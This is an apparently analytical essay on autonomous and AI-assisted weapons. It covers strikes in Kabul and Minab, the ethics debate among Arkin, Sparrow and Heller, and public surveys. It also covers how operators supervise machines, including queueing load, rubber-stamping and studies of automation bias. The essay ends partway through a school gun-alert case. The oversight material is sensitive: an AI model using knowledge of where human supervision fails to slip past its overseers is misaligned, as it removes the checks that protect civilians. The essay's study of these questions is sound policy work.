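The missile struck at 4:53 p.m. and killed three men and seven children. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. The Center for Civilians in Conflict's *Responding to Kabul Strike Investigation, CIVIC Calls for Overdue Changes* names the others as his children Zamir, 20, Faisal, 16, and Farzad, 10, his cousin Naser, 30, and five younger children: Arwin, 7, Benyamin, 6, Malika and Somaya, both 3, and Hayat, 2.

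The strike team had good reason to suspect the compound. McKenzie still considered it an ISIS-K site, and attackers fired rockets from near it the next day. But Corollas are very common in Kabul, so a white one stopping there was weak evidence of a bomb. The later observations added little, because men carrying bags and jugs look much the same whether they work for an aid group or a terrorist cell. The team's observations over eight hours all relied on the same early assumption about the car, so they were not the separate checks they seemed to be.

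The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), a summary of the Air Force inspector general's findings, blamed a U.S. drone strike in Kabul on execution errors, communication breakdowns and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. It found no violation of law. JURIST's *Military investigation finds US Kabul drone strike caused by errors* (2021) reports that the inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, also said the team had failed to notice a child just before the strike.

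McKenzie told reporters at a briefing that it "was not a rushed strike". Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* notes that Said concluded otherwise, finding that the short timeline had made it difficult to do the careful analysis needed to catch such errors. McKenzie himself said at the same briefing that his forces had no time to study the normal pattern of life around the car, so the team couldn't know how many innocent drivers made similar trips.

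### The Minab strike of February 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The fullest account of the causes is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which relies heavily on unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation.

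Commercial satellite images are independent evidence that the building was recognisable as a school. It stood on land that had belonged to a Revolutionary Guard compound, but by 2017 walls and entrances apparently separated it from the base. A 2018 image shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. One American analyst reportedly noticed changes to the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. That database still classed the site as a military facility seven years later.

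The officials described several failures besides the old data. The order to strike more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours left little time for checking. Some staff relied too heavily on Maven, Palantir software that combines intelligence for commanders, and expected it to flag outdated information. Work on target lists took several minutes instead of the hours it had once taken. The Pentagon had also cut the Central Command team that assesses risks to civilians from ten people to one, and nobody from that team reviewed the site. The officials weren't sure that a review would have caught the error.

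Palantir denies responsibility for the underlying data and says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. How much Maven influenced the choice of the school isn't publicly known. According to NDTV, the Pentagon told reporters that its AI doesn't "autonomously select or strike targets". That is a general assurance from an interested party, but no public evidence contradicts it in this case.

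A UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that American forces carried out the strike and that it was a war crime. The mission found no evidence of military use at the school and concluded that the Americans had relied on intelligence about a senior commander at the site without verifying it properly, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. Pentagon officials put more weight on the outdated classification, though both explanations could be true. The United States hadn't publicly accepted responsibility by September. In October, officials planned to hold back the Pentagon's report until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

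A target list is more like the closed zone than the station, because most of the 1,000 entries may well have been military, and a reviewer who approved them all would usually have been right. But even if 99.9% were correct, one was still wrong, and in this case a strike based on a single wrong entry killed more than 150 people. Checking the database entry more carefully would not have revealed the school, because the entry itself was wrong. Palantir has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind each target, and a person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that it has already caught some anomalies. Some targeting experts also suggest automatically comparing each target with public sources such as Google Maps and sending any mismatch to a person. That check would use evidence from outside the military database, where the signs of a school were easiest to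 find.

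## Whether full autonomy can be justified among civilians

People chose the target in Kabul and reviewed the one in Minab, yet both strikes killed civilians. Supporters of full autonomy argue that because people make such bad judgments, a machine that fires without human involvement might do less harm.

### The case for removing the person

Some of the reasons for autonomy are purely military. The philosopher Robert Sparrow supports a ban on autonomous weapons, but in *Robots and Respect* he explains how remote pilots' dependence on radio and satellites pushes armies towards autonomy. Limited bandwidth caps the number of drones an army can fly at once. Submarines have to stay silent to avoid detection, and in a war between major powers each side would attack the other's communication satellites early on. Air combat already strains human reaction times. Drone pilots also get bored and tired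 on long flights, which leads to accidents.

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist, expects robots to behave more ethically than soldiers and gave his reasons in a collection from the UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2017). Robots could reduce the number of soldiers needed for a mission and take over the most dangerous jobs. His better-known argument is humanitarian. A soldier who can't tell whether someone is armed may shoot because waiting could get him killed. A robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until it has confirmed that the person is armed. It also feels no fear, anger or desire for revenge, and it could combine reports from many sensors faster than a person could. Designers can also build it without the kind of confirmation bias that Arkin thinks contributed to the USS Vincennes shooting down an airliner.

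Arkin has built a prototype of what he calls an ethical governor, software that checks each attack before the weapon fires. It blocks any attack that violates a list of prohibitions drawn from the law of war and the rules of engagement, and it also requires that a human commander has ordered the mission. Sparrow objects that ethics isn't a tidy set of rules, and that the governor doesn't solve the problem of recognising objects. If the camera software misidentifies an umbrella as a rifle, the governor will apply the rule for rifles to the umbrella. Arkin wrote in 2017 that battlefield use of such systems was probably "a decade or two away".

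In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, the law professor Kevin Jon Heller argues that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and keeps his temper. Real soldiers are tired, frightened and prone to prejudice and faulty reasoning, especially in combat. Heller thinks autonomous weapons will eventually follow the law of war better than people ever have.

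The Kabul strike supports his point about human judgement, since investigators blamed confirmation bias. The strike on the school in Minab supports it less, because an autonomous missile using the same faulty database entry would have hit the same building.

Most of the advantages Arkin claims for autonomous weapons also don't require full autonomy. A remotely controlled robot is just as expendable, and its operator sits out of range and has less reason to be afraid. Software can combine sensor readings for a person to review. Only speed, the ability to operate after losing the communications link, and savings in staff depend on removing the person altogether. An autonomous weapon should therefore be compared with the same weapon under supervision, as well as with a frightened soldier. Distance has its own dangers, however. Heller quotes a drone pilot who compared killing people to squashing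 an ant.

### Reading intentions

Human Rights Watch (2012) called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons partly because they would lack the human qualities that restrain people from killing civilians. Among civilians, the most important of these is probably the ability to read intentions. Human Rights Watch argued in 2013 that when fighters wear no uniform, soldiers have to judge a person's intentions. They do this partly by relating to the person's emotional state, which may be impossible to program. In one example from the organisation, a frightened mother runs after her two children, shouting at them to stop playing with toy guns near a soldier. A person would probably understand the scene, but a machine might detect two armed figures and a third running towards it.

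Heller replies that the law depends on intentions less often than critics suppose. An enemy soldier's uniform makes him a lawful target whatever he is thinking, unless he is out of action. Surrender depends on recognised signs, such as raised hands or a white flag. Whether a civilian is taking part in hostilities depends mostly on the act's purpose, which an observer can often see, rather than on the person's state of mind. In the toy-gun example, a machine could tell a toy from a real gun and translate what the mother shouts, perhaps better than a foreign soldier could. People can't reliably judge intentions either, which is why fighters have pretended to be civilians for centuries.

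He concedes that in one version of the example, where the toys look real and the mother shouts nothing as clear as "play" or "toy", a soldier would be better at seeing that the children are playing and that she fears a terrible misunderstanding.

This is the normal case in an ambiguous civilian setting, although Heller treats it as an exception, which it may be in a war between uniformed armies. Nobody near the gate wears an enemy uniform, and the policing test depends on whether this particular person is about to kill someone. Heller's evidence on recognition is also weaker than it looks. He cites a detector that recognises some types of gun with nearly 95% certainty, but most of its alerts would be false where almost nobody is armed.

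Sparrow gives examples closer to civilian life. In many parts of the world men carry weapons as a matter of honour, children climb on old tanks in playgrounds, and a badly wounded soldier can look much like one lying in ambush. Sparrow thought that a machine would need human-level general intelligence to make many of these distinctions, and in 2023 Heller still expected such intelligence to be decades away. AI has improved so quickly since then that neither judgement is a safe basis for ruling out full autonomy forever. The maker of a weapon would still have to show that its software can make these distinctions with the sensors and time available at a particular site.

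A machine could ask a person about cases it can't resolve. Sparrow objects that a machine that judges attacks unreliably will also be unreliable at noticing which attacks are doubtful. This is a good argument against letting the machine pick out the hard cases, but it is much weaker against a fixed rule that sends every possible attack on a person to an operator, because the machine then only has to recognise that the target may be a person. However, a weapon that follows such a rule isn't fully autonomous against people.

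Critics also say that machines lack compassion. Heller discusses British soldiers at Anzio in the Second World War who saw a German enjoying the spring weather, unaware that they could shoot him, and scared him away instead. Their sergeant said they should have killed him, because he would tell his friends where the trenches were. Heller has some sympathy with the sergeant, since an enemy who goes free may kill later. He also thinks that anger and stress in combat do more harm than compassion does good. His argument depends on the man being an enemy soldier. It does not apply to a guard who takes pity on a confused trespasser and holds fire, because the policing test requires that anyway.

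### Whether fewer errors would be enough

Sparrow doubts that making fewer mistakes than soldiers is the right standard for a machine, even if a machine could meet it. An army that negligently kills two civilians for every ten fighters can't excuse itself by saying that other armies usually kill three. Soldiers are free not to attack civilians, so it is reasonable to expect them never to do so deliberately, even though some do. A commander who sends in a machine that will predictably break the rules sometimes has accepted those violations in advance.

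Supporters could answer that civilians would choose the safer weapon. Sparrow considers a claim that people in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred American drone strikes to the Pakistani army's far more destructive operations. He thinks this kind of consent is close to coercion, because people who probably did nothing to cause the conflict have to choose between two threats to their lives.

He is right that their preference doesn't justify an attack. It is still a good reason to use the less deadly weapon if an attack is going to happen anyway, and Sparrow agrees that there would be a strong argument for a weapon that killed fewer civilians. Christof Heyns, the former UN expert on unlawful killings, wrote that states might even have an obligation to use such a weapon. So far, the argument rests on forecasts. Arkin described what robots may be able to do one day, and Heller described what he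 considers a matter of time. Neither forecast shows that an autonomous weapon in a town would make fewer errors than the same weapon with a competent operator.

### Respect for the person killed

Heyns also argued that a machine, even one more accurate than a person, "cannot do justice to the gravity of the decision" to use force (quoted in Heller). He thought a human should decide afresh each time, and that letting a machine decide may amount to treating the victim as an object.

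Sparrow develops the idea from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who held that even in war, whatever one person intentionally does to another must be aimed at him as a subject. A soldier who asks whether a man is a civilian, and so has a right not to be attacked, acknowledges the man's humanity. When a machine picks the target, nobody seems to have considered him.

One reply is that a weapon only carries out rules that people gave it, so the commander who launched it does the killing. The commander doesn't know who will die, but neither does an officer who fires a cruise missile at a set of coordinates. Heller adds the examples of a bomber crew at 25,000 feet, torpedoes that since the 1960s have homed in on any submarine within range, and soldiers who fire into an area without aiming at anyone. He also thinks some victims might prefer to be killed by a machine, since it has no racial hatred and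 may kill more quickly.

Sparrow accepts much of this reply and changes the objection. He argues that what counts as respect is partly a matter of convention. Mutilating an enemy's corpse causes the dead man no suffering, but it is widely considered a war crime because it expresses contempt for his humanity. If most people feel the same about sending a robot to kill, sending one is disrespectful, even if a commander is clearly responsible. Sparrow admits that this case against autonomous weapons is weaker than critics might like, but he thinks it is enough to justify a treaty banning them.

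Heller's comparisons are persuasive for a battlefield but much less so for a gate in a town. Police may not shell a street or fire into an area in the hope of hitting a criminal. They need a reason to shoot each particular person. An autonomous weapon that killed unidentified members of a category would therefore resemble no accepted police practice. Sparrow's argument is weak in a different way, because it depends on what people actually think.

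### What people in nine countries think

Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries. The polling company Ipsos questioned members of its online panels between 28 January and 2 March 2026, with quotas for age, gender and region. Respondents rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). The most extreme use was a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention. Respondents also rated, on a similar scale, how far they agreed that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control.

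| Country | AI suggests attack options during combat | AI destroys enemy units without human intervention | Agreement that machines should never decide life and death alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 4.45 | 3.89 | 6.13 |
| Germany | 4.80 | 4.15 | 6.17 |
| Finland | 4.58 | 4.22 | 6.12 |
| United States | 4.83 | 4.31 | 6.05 |
| France | 4.93 | 4.42 | 6.12 |
| Italy | 4.93 | 4.65 | 6.14 |
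| Spain | 5.12 | 4.87 | 6.09 |
| China | 5.40 | 4.98 | 5.49 |
| Taiwan | 5.28 | 5.06 | 5.71 |

The fully autonomous system was the least popular of the six uses in every country, but its average fell below the midpoint only in the United Kingdom. This is hard to reconcile with the last column, where the same populations strongly agree that machines should never decide alone. Perhaps "enemy units" made people think of tanks, or the word "defence" reassured them.

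The averages may overstate support because people who rated none of the six uses tended to be more opposed to lethal autonomy on principle. About 10% of respondents in China and Taiwan, and about a third in France, gave no rating for the autonomous system. Jungherr and colleagues also found that people's views on whether AI was good for society were linked to their ratings of the autonomous system about four times as strongly as moral opposition to such weapons was.

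Sparrow wrote in 2016 that the public was revolted by the idea of autonomous weapons. The survey found unease about a defensive system on a battlefield, but not the widespread revulsion that his argument depends on. It didn't cover weapons used among civilians, which people might well tolerate less.

### Who answers for an error nobody foresaw

Human Rights Watch also warned in 2012 that it would be difficult to hold anyone accountable for harm by autonomous weapons, which would weaken the law's power to deter future violations. To convict someone of a war crime, prosecutors generally have to show that the person intended it, knew it would happen or, under some rules, knowingly took the risk. If a weapon kills civilians in a way that nobody foresaw, there may be nobody to convict, and a court can't punish the machine instead. Critics call this an accountability gap. They also worry that programmers,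 commanders and manufacturers would blame one another.

Heller replies that one guilty person is enough to close the gap. In his example, a weapon misidentifies police uniforms as military ones and kills a group of policemen. The officer who activated it may have known nothing about the flaw, but a programmer who saw it in testing could be guilty. Commanders also remain answerable for choosing to activate the weapon, and a commander who keeps using it after it has behaved unpredictably can hardly claim to be surprised when it does so again.

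Some errors by machines would still leave no one criminally liable, but Heller points out that human soldiers make such errors too. A soldier who honestly mistakes an ambulance for a tank hasn't committed a war crime, even if he was grossly careless. The Kabul inquiry found no violation of law, although people had made every decision. For Heller, the only question is whether machines would make more of these errors than soldiers do.

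This is a good answer for the law of war, which is lenient towards honest mistakes. Peacetime law is often stricter. In many countries a court can imprison a police officer whose gross negligence kills someone. If a police force replaced that officer with a machine and nobody could have foreseen its error, the victim's family would lose a remedy they have now.

Many errors are also more foreseeable than they seem. A commander can't predict which passer-by a gun will mistake for an attacker, but anyone who has estimated the false matches at the site knows roughly how many to expect. A commander who activates the gun anyway should answer for the resulting deaths, as should the officials who approved its use there. But holding them responsible wouldn't explain why the gun killed a particular person. A police officer who shoots someone can say what they saw and why they fired, while a commander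 who switched on a gun three hours earlier can explain only its settings.

### From an incoming missile to a person at a gate

The strength of the arguments for and against full autonomy depends on the target and the place. The table compares a missile heading for a warship with a person walking up to a guarded gate in a town.

| Argument | Missile heading for a ship | Person at a gate |
|---|---|---|
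| Speed | Strong, because the crew may have only seconds | Weak, because guards can usually close the gate, give a warning and wait |
| Lost radio links | Weak, because the crew is on board | Weak, because a cable or a guard on site can replace the radio |
| Fewer people at risk | Strong, because the missile threatens the whole crew | Supports moving the guard to safety, after which there is less reason to shoot |
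| No fear or revenge | Useful, because a frightened crew can misread a track | Useful, but a remote operator is out of danger too |
| Fewer errors | Plausible, because few harmless things fly like a missile | Unproven, and most alerts may be false |
| Machines can't read intentions | Rarely matters | Matters in nearly every case |
| Disrespect for the victim | Mostly irrelevant, unless the track is an airliner | Applies fully |
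| Nobody answerable | Limited, because the crew is watching and can stop the gun | Serious, because nobody judged this person |

Arkin's best argument is that a robot needn't shoot first, and at the gate this favours restraint. If the machine can safely wait until it is sure, it can usually wait for a person's decision as well. The exception is a machine with people close behind it, such as a gun at the entrance to a crowded barracks.

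Losing the link to the operator matters more for weapons that travel, such as the drones in Ukraine that keep operating despite jamming. Over a town, however, a lost link is a reason to break off the attack, because nobody can see who has walked into the target area.

The hardest case for opponents of full autonomy is a gunman already shooting into a crowd. The threat is visible, police could lawfully fire, and someone may die with every second of delay. A machine would still have to distinguish him from an off-duty officer who has drawn a gun to stop him, and an operator looking at the same picture might need only a few seconds to approve the shot. A weapon ready to fire at anyone who seems to be shooting would also have to be switched on every ordinary day, when there is no gunman and every match is false. At most sites, the danger on those days is likely to outweigh the benefit of saving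 a few seconds in an attack.

A better average record wouldn't settle the matter either. Heyns objects even to an accurate machine. An average can also conceal poor performance around civilians, since a weapon used almost entirely against tanks could have an excellent record and still be dangerous in a market.

Full autonomy is easiest to justify for weapons that target missiles, submarines, aircraft and tanks in areas with few civilians. Sparrow thinks machines may be able to tell lawful from unlawful targets reliably in such areas, although recognising a surrender or a disabled crew would remain difficult. He doubts they will be able to tell targets apart reliably in cities for the foreseeable future. For weapons that fire at people among civilians, the arguments for full autonomy are either weak or apply equally to supervised weapons, so present evidence does not justify it.

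### Unarmed patrol

Full autonomy in moving and sensing is reasonable for a patrol robot, within limits that people have set. Nobody needs to approve each turn it makes or each picture it takes. To move safely, the robot has to estimate where people are and roughly where they are going, but not why, and it can stop when its estimates are uncertain. The site manager remains accountable for its route, its speed and what it records.

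Letting the robot label people is harder to defend. A robot can correctly report that a man has stood beside a loading door for twenty minutes, but calling him suspicious is a claim about his intentions, and he may be waiting for a lift home.

The arguments for autonomy give little support to automatic labelling. An analyst can usually look at the video within a minute, and a robot that has lost its connection can't call a guard anyway. A machine has the advantage of feeling no hostility towards the man, but its software may be wrong more often about some groups than others, for example if its training pictures included few people from those groups.

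The dignity objection is milder here because the man is alive and can complain. He still has a grievance if a guard searches him because of a label that no person considered. He is entitled to know who was responsible for the label, and being told that the software flagged him isn't an adequate answer.

### What better technology could change

Better sensors and software could largely remove the objection that machines confuse umbrellas with rifles. They might also solve the problem of recognising surrender. Reading intentions is harder, partly because some relevant facts aren't visible, such as whether a man with a gun has a permit. But a guard can find that out by asking, and a machine that can hold a conversation might do the same. The objection that machines can't read intentions could weaken too, if long trials at real sites showed that they judged people as well as trained guards do.

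The accountability gap would shrink as errors became rarer, but it wouldn't disappear, because nobody would have expected some of the remaining errors. Legislators could do more about the gap than engineers could. For example, they could require whoever deploys the weapon to compensate victims whether or not anyone was at fault, although compensation wouldn't satisfy a family that wants someone to stand trial.

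No improvement in accuracy would answer Heyns's objection, but a change in public attitudes could weaken it if Sparrow is right that respect depends partly on convention.

One objection to autonomous weapons would grow stronger as the weapons improved. Governments may be readier to go to war if machines fight in place of their soldiers, and Heller considers this the most persuasive argument against autonomous weapons. He thinks critics even understate it, because weapons that spared civilians would make going to war politically easier still. But he replies that most weapons developed over the past century have had the same effect. Similarly, a police force that no longer has to risk its officers may send an armed machine to a siege where it would once have waited and negotiated.

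Better technology could also weaken the case for full autonomy. Radio links that resist jamming would let an operator stay in contact with a drone until impact, and clearer pictures would let a person judge them faster.

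## Choosing a form of supervision and checking that it works

A buyer who has decided that a machine needs a supervisor can choose approval of each action, a veto over actions already under way, or limits set before the machine starts. The right choice depends on how long the supervisor has to decide, what they can see that the machine cannot, and what happens if they do nothing or the link to the machine fails.

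### How to choose

Time is the first consideration because too little of it can rule out both approval and veto. The available time runs from when a usable picture reaches the operator to the last moment at which a stop would still work. Link delays and other queued alerts use up part of it. A guard who receives a patrol robot's alert usually has minutes, while the crew of the British Rapier missile had six seconds. If there is too little time for approval, there is usually too little for a veto, because the operator still has to notice the problem, understand it and react.

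An operator also needs sources of evidence that the machine doesn't have, such as a second camera, a loudspeaker, a list of that night's contractors or a guard who can walk over. If a seller can't name any, the operator is mostly there to take the blame for the machine's mistakes.

Operators will sometimes do nothing, because they are busy, unsure or asleep. The machine then waits under approval supervision and goes ahead under veto supervision. The buyer should choose the form in which inaction leads to the less harmful mistake. A gun at a town gate should not fire until someone approves the shot, while a warship's defence against missiles may have to fire unless someone stops it.

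Finally, the link to the operator may fail. A gun that needs approval can then hold its fire, but a gun under veto supervision becomes fully autonomous unless its designers have made it stop. Limits stored on the machine still work without the link, so a machine should have them even when an operator approves every action.

| Form | Fits when | Examples | Poor choice when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | The action could seriously hurt someone, there is time to check, and waiting is the safer mistake | A call to armed police; a shot at a person among civilians | Requests arrive faster than people can check them |
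| Veto | The machine repeats an action, and the operator can stop it before errors do much harm | Routine recorded warnings; a ship's missile defence | The first action could kill a civilian |
| Preset limits alone | The action does little harm, or nobody could react in time and conditions will stay the same | A patrol route; a tank's defence against rockets where nobody is on foot | People may enter the area or change status after activation |

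Some machines fit none of the rows. If the operator of an armed gate has two seconds to judge each person, approval is too slow, a veto comes too late, and no preset limit can reliably separate visitors from attackers. The owner can change the site, for example by moving the outer fence so that people take a minute to reach the gate. If that isn't possible, the gate shouldn't have a gun that selects its own targets.

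*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that veto supervision turns into rubber-stamping under realistic conditions, because people trust the machine too much and it works faster than they can think. This is a fair description of what happens when one person has to watch too many machines, but it is too sweeping for a robot that plays recorded warnings.

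### How many machines one person can supervise

Suppose, for illustration, that 20 patrol robots each send six alerts an hour, and an operator needs 45 seconds to check each one. Checking all 120 alerts would take 90 minutes every hour, which is more than one person can do. With ten robots, it would take 45 minutes, or 75% of one person's time.

A load of 75% sounds comfortable, but alerts don't arrive at even intervals. If they arrive at random and every check takes the same time, queueing theory gives the average wait before the operator starts on an alert:

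average wait = (load × checking time) ÷ (2 × (1 − load))

The load is the share of the operator's time that the checks take up.

| Robots | Alerts an hour | Load on one operator | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30 | 38% | 14 seconds |
| 10 | 60 | 75% | 68 seconds |
| 13 | 78 | 98% | 15 minutes |
| 20 | 120 | 150% | Keeps growing |

With ten robots, three out of four alerts arrive while the operator is busy with another alert, and the average wait is longer than the check. If each robot waits 30 seconds for a veto before playing a warning, many warnings will play before the operator has checked the alert.

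A lone operator can keep up with 20 robots only by cutting each check to 30 seconds and never pausing. The manager would then see an empty queue and might conclude that supervision was working. A second operator sharing the queue would bring the load on each back to 75%. Even that leaves little room for breaks or a real incident, which could occupy one operator for 20 minutes. Alerts also come in clusters, since a hailstorm or a football crowd can set off every robot at once. A planner should therefore staff for the busiest hour and decide beforehand which robots will stop if the queue gets too long.

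Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) report in *Beyond Targeting* that an American corps using the Maven software needed 20 people for targeting work that had taken 2,000 in 2003. If the output was the same, each person was responsible for a hundred times as many targets. Much of the earlier work was presumably clerical, and losing it does no harm. But with fewer people handling each target, there are also fewer chances for someone to notice that a building is a school.

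### How people respond to a machine's advice

Even an operator with plenty of time may rely on a machine more than its accuracy warrants, an error psychologists call automation bias. The opposite error, rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine, is called algorithm aversion.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; published in a journal in 2024), Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries. Participants used features such as tail shape to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which they had seven or ten seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. In most of these rounds, they then received advice from what the researchers described as either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether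 they described the adviser as extensively tested.

Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the predicted rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, peaked at 25% for those with a moderate amount, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Some of the advice was right, so these figures measure reliance rather than error. They still suggest that a short introductory course could make operators more trusting without making them more careful.

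*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found much heavier reliance. Participants saw a series of eight images, each shown for 650 milliseconds and marked as showing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and the participant had to say from memory whether it showed enemies or civilians. A robot gave its opinion, and the participant answered again and then chose whether to fire a missile. The robot had warned that it could be wrong, and it agreed or disagreed at random.

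| | Laboratory experiment | Online experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| Correct before the robot's opinion | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

Making the machine less humanlike barely reduced people's deference to it. When its answer appeared in a plain text box, people still reversed their own answers in 65.1% of the cases where the two differed. *People Copy the Actions of Artificial Intelligence* found similar deference in an earlier experiment in a security setting. No unaided participant identified person C as the terrorist, but 35% did after hearing that an AI had chosen C.

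Holbrook and colleagues tested people who weren't soldiers, using a memory task that gave no feedback and bore little resemblance to military targeting. Newer studies have recruited participants with more relevant backgrounds, and their results are more encouraging.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the American military academy at West Point, who did the aircraft task in May 2025, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the nine-country study. Across all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. When the advice was wrong, the researchers' statistical model predicted that cadets would follow it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%. Cadets also paid more attention to testing. They changed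 their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for an untested one, and it made little difference whether the adviser was human.

Training may explain the gap, but the cadets were also better at the task. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, about the same as guessing. The model adjusts for practice scores but can't account for every difference between the groups.

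The researchers also report that both groups rejected correct advice about 45% of the time, and conclude that aversion is more common than bias. That figure is doubtful because the analysis seems to include rounds in which a cadet already had the right answer and had no reason to change it. The cadets did 1,180 easy rounds and received AI advice in about 44% of them, or roughly 519, which is almost exactly the 516 rounds in the analysis.

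The largest recent study of serving military personnel is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. They built a replica of a real targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract quoted by Schneier in *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software. The gap was widest when many civilians were at risk, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no automation bias.

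This is good evidence that soldiers don't always defer to software, but weaker evidence that their approvals are sound. Someone can trust software less than they trust an analyst and still approve too many of the strikes that each recommends. Participants in an experiment also know that researchers are watching, and they don't have a commander waiting for the next target.

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the American army and naval war colleges. The officers trusted AI more when it had non-lethal uses, a degree of human control and international oversight. The survey shows what officers want from such systems, but not how well they would catch the systems' errors. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring this. Participants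 chose whether to shoot in simulated battlefield scenes, with or without software that labelled what was on the screen. In simple scenes, where people trusted their own eyes, the labels made no significant difference.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Holbrook and colleagues' participants had to answer from a faint memory, and those who deferred to the robot had been less sure of their first answer than those who did not. The Australian participants could see the scene clearly. People probably rely on a machine most when their own evidence is poor, which is also when a second opinion matters most. Giving operators better evidence may therefore help more than warning them not to trust the machine.

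Holbrook and colleagues suggest making operators think before they see the machine's advice, or showing the advice only on request. Both ideas are worth trying, but most participants in their own study changed their answers even after committing to them. Recording operators' first answers also lets an assessor see how often they change them after seeing the advice, and whether the changes are for the better.

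### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait. The two crew members, Kevin Main and David Williams, died. On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed an American F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Nathan White.

In the first case, the Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar. A British board of inquiry found that the criteria for this classification were too broad and that the aircraft's friend-or-foe transponder had probably failed. The battery was also missing communications equipment, so its crew couldn't see the wider picture of aircraft in the area. They had about a minute to decide. Their training had concentrated on recognising threats and done little to prepare them for false alarms. In the second case,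 the software reported a ballistic missile that didn't exist.

Horowitz and Kahn describe the accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures, made easier by an established habit of leaving the system on its automatic settings. That habit made sense for a heavy missile attack, but a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, counted only nine engagements of ballistic missiles in this war, compared with 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. With more than 4,000 friendly flights for every missile engagement, even a very low rate of misclassification was likely to kill someone eventually.

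The operators at the battery gave the Tornado's crew little protection. A minute was enough time to press a button or make a call, but without the missing equipment they couldn't reach anyone useful, and they had little information that the software lacked. According to the inquiry, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as it changed course if the operators had waited. But waiting would have been dangerous if the track had been a real missile aimed at their radar. A link to the wider air picture would have given them a way to tell whether it was a missile or an aircraft.

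### The dispute over Lavender

Lavender is Israeli army software that estimates how likely a person in Gaza is to belong to an armed group. It scores people from 1 to 100, according to Responsible Statecraft. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that the army had relied heavily on Lavender to choose people to attack. Some officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on a name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. Abraham also reported that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people and that the army knew the software was wrong in about 10% of cases.

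The Israeli army acknowledged that Lavender existed but described it as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It said its systems were "designed to aid human analysis, not to replace it", as quoted in a 2026 article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development site. It also called the published figures "baseless in fact". An article in the legal journal Justice sets out the Israeli army's principle that only a military commander can make the final decision to use force.

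Kahn and colleagues think the reports that officers made decisions in seconds were probably wrong. They cite later Washington Post reporting and argue that the software's use reflected how much uncertainty commanders were willing to accept. If they are right, the officers may have had more time than +972 reported, but a commander who accepts a low score still exposes more civilians to attack. The army's principle that a commander makes the final decision doesn't guarantee a longer review, because a commander can make that decision in 20 seconds.

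Checking 37,000 names for 20 seconds each would take one person about 206 hours, or five working weeks. At 200 seconds each, it would take a year. An error rate of 10% would put about 3,700 people on the list by mistake, and quickly confirming that each person is male would remove few of them, because most men in Gaza aren't fighters. Records of what each officer saw, and for how long, could show which of the conflicting accounts is closer to the truth. The Cove's article concludes that even on the army's account, the procedure lacks the documentation to withstand an independent review.

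Careful checks of each name would also leave the number of attacks unchanged. Shereshevsky gives the example of a human-led process that finds 100 lawful targets a year and software that finds 50 a day. With the software, an army that previously could not attack everything the law allowed might come much closer to doing so. He and the law scholar Yuval Shany suggest presuming that strikes that rely on such software are illegal once expected civilian harm passes a fixed threshold.

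### The school alert near Baltimore

On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was sitting outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice. He had put an empty, crumpled Doritos bag in his pocket. Omnilert software that searches the school's camera images for guns raised an alert.

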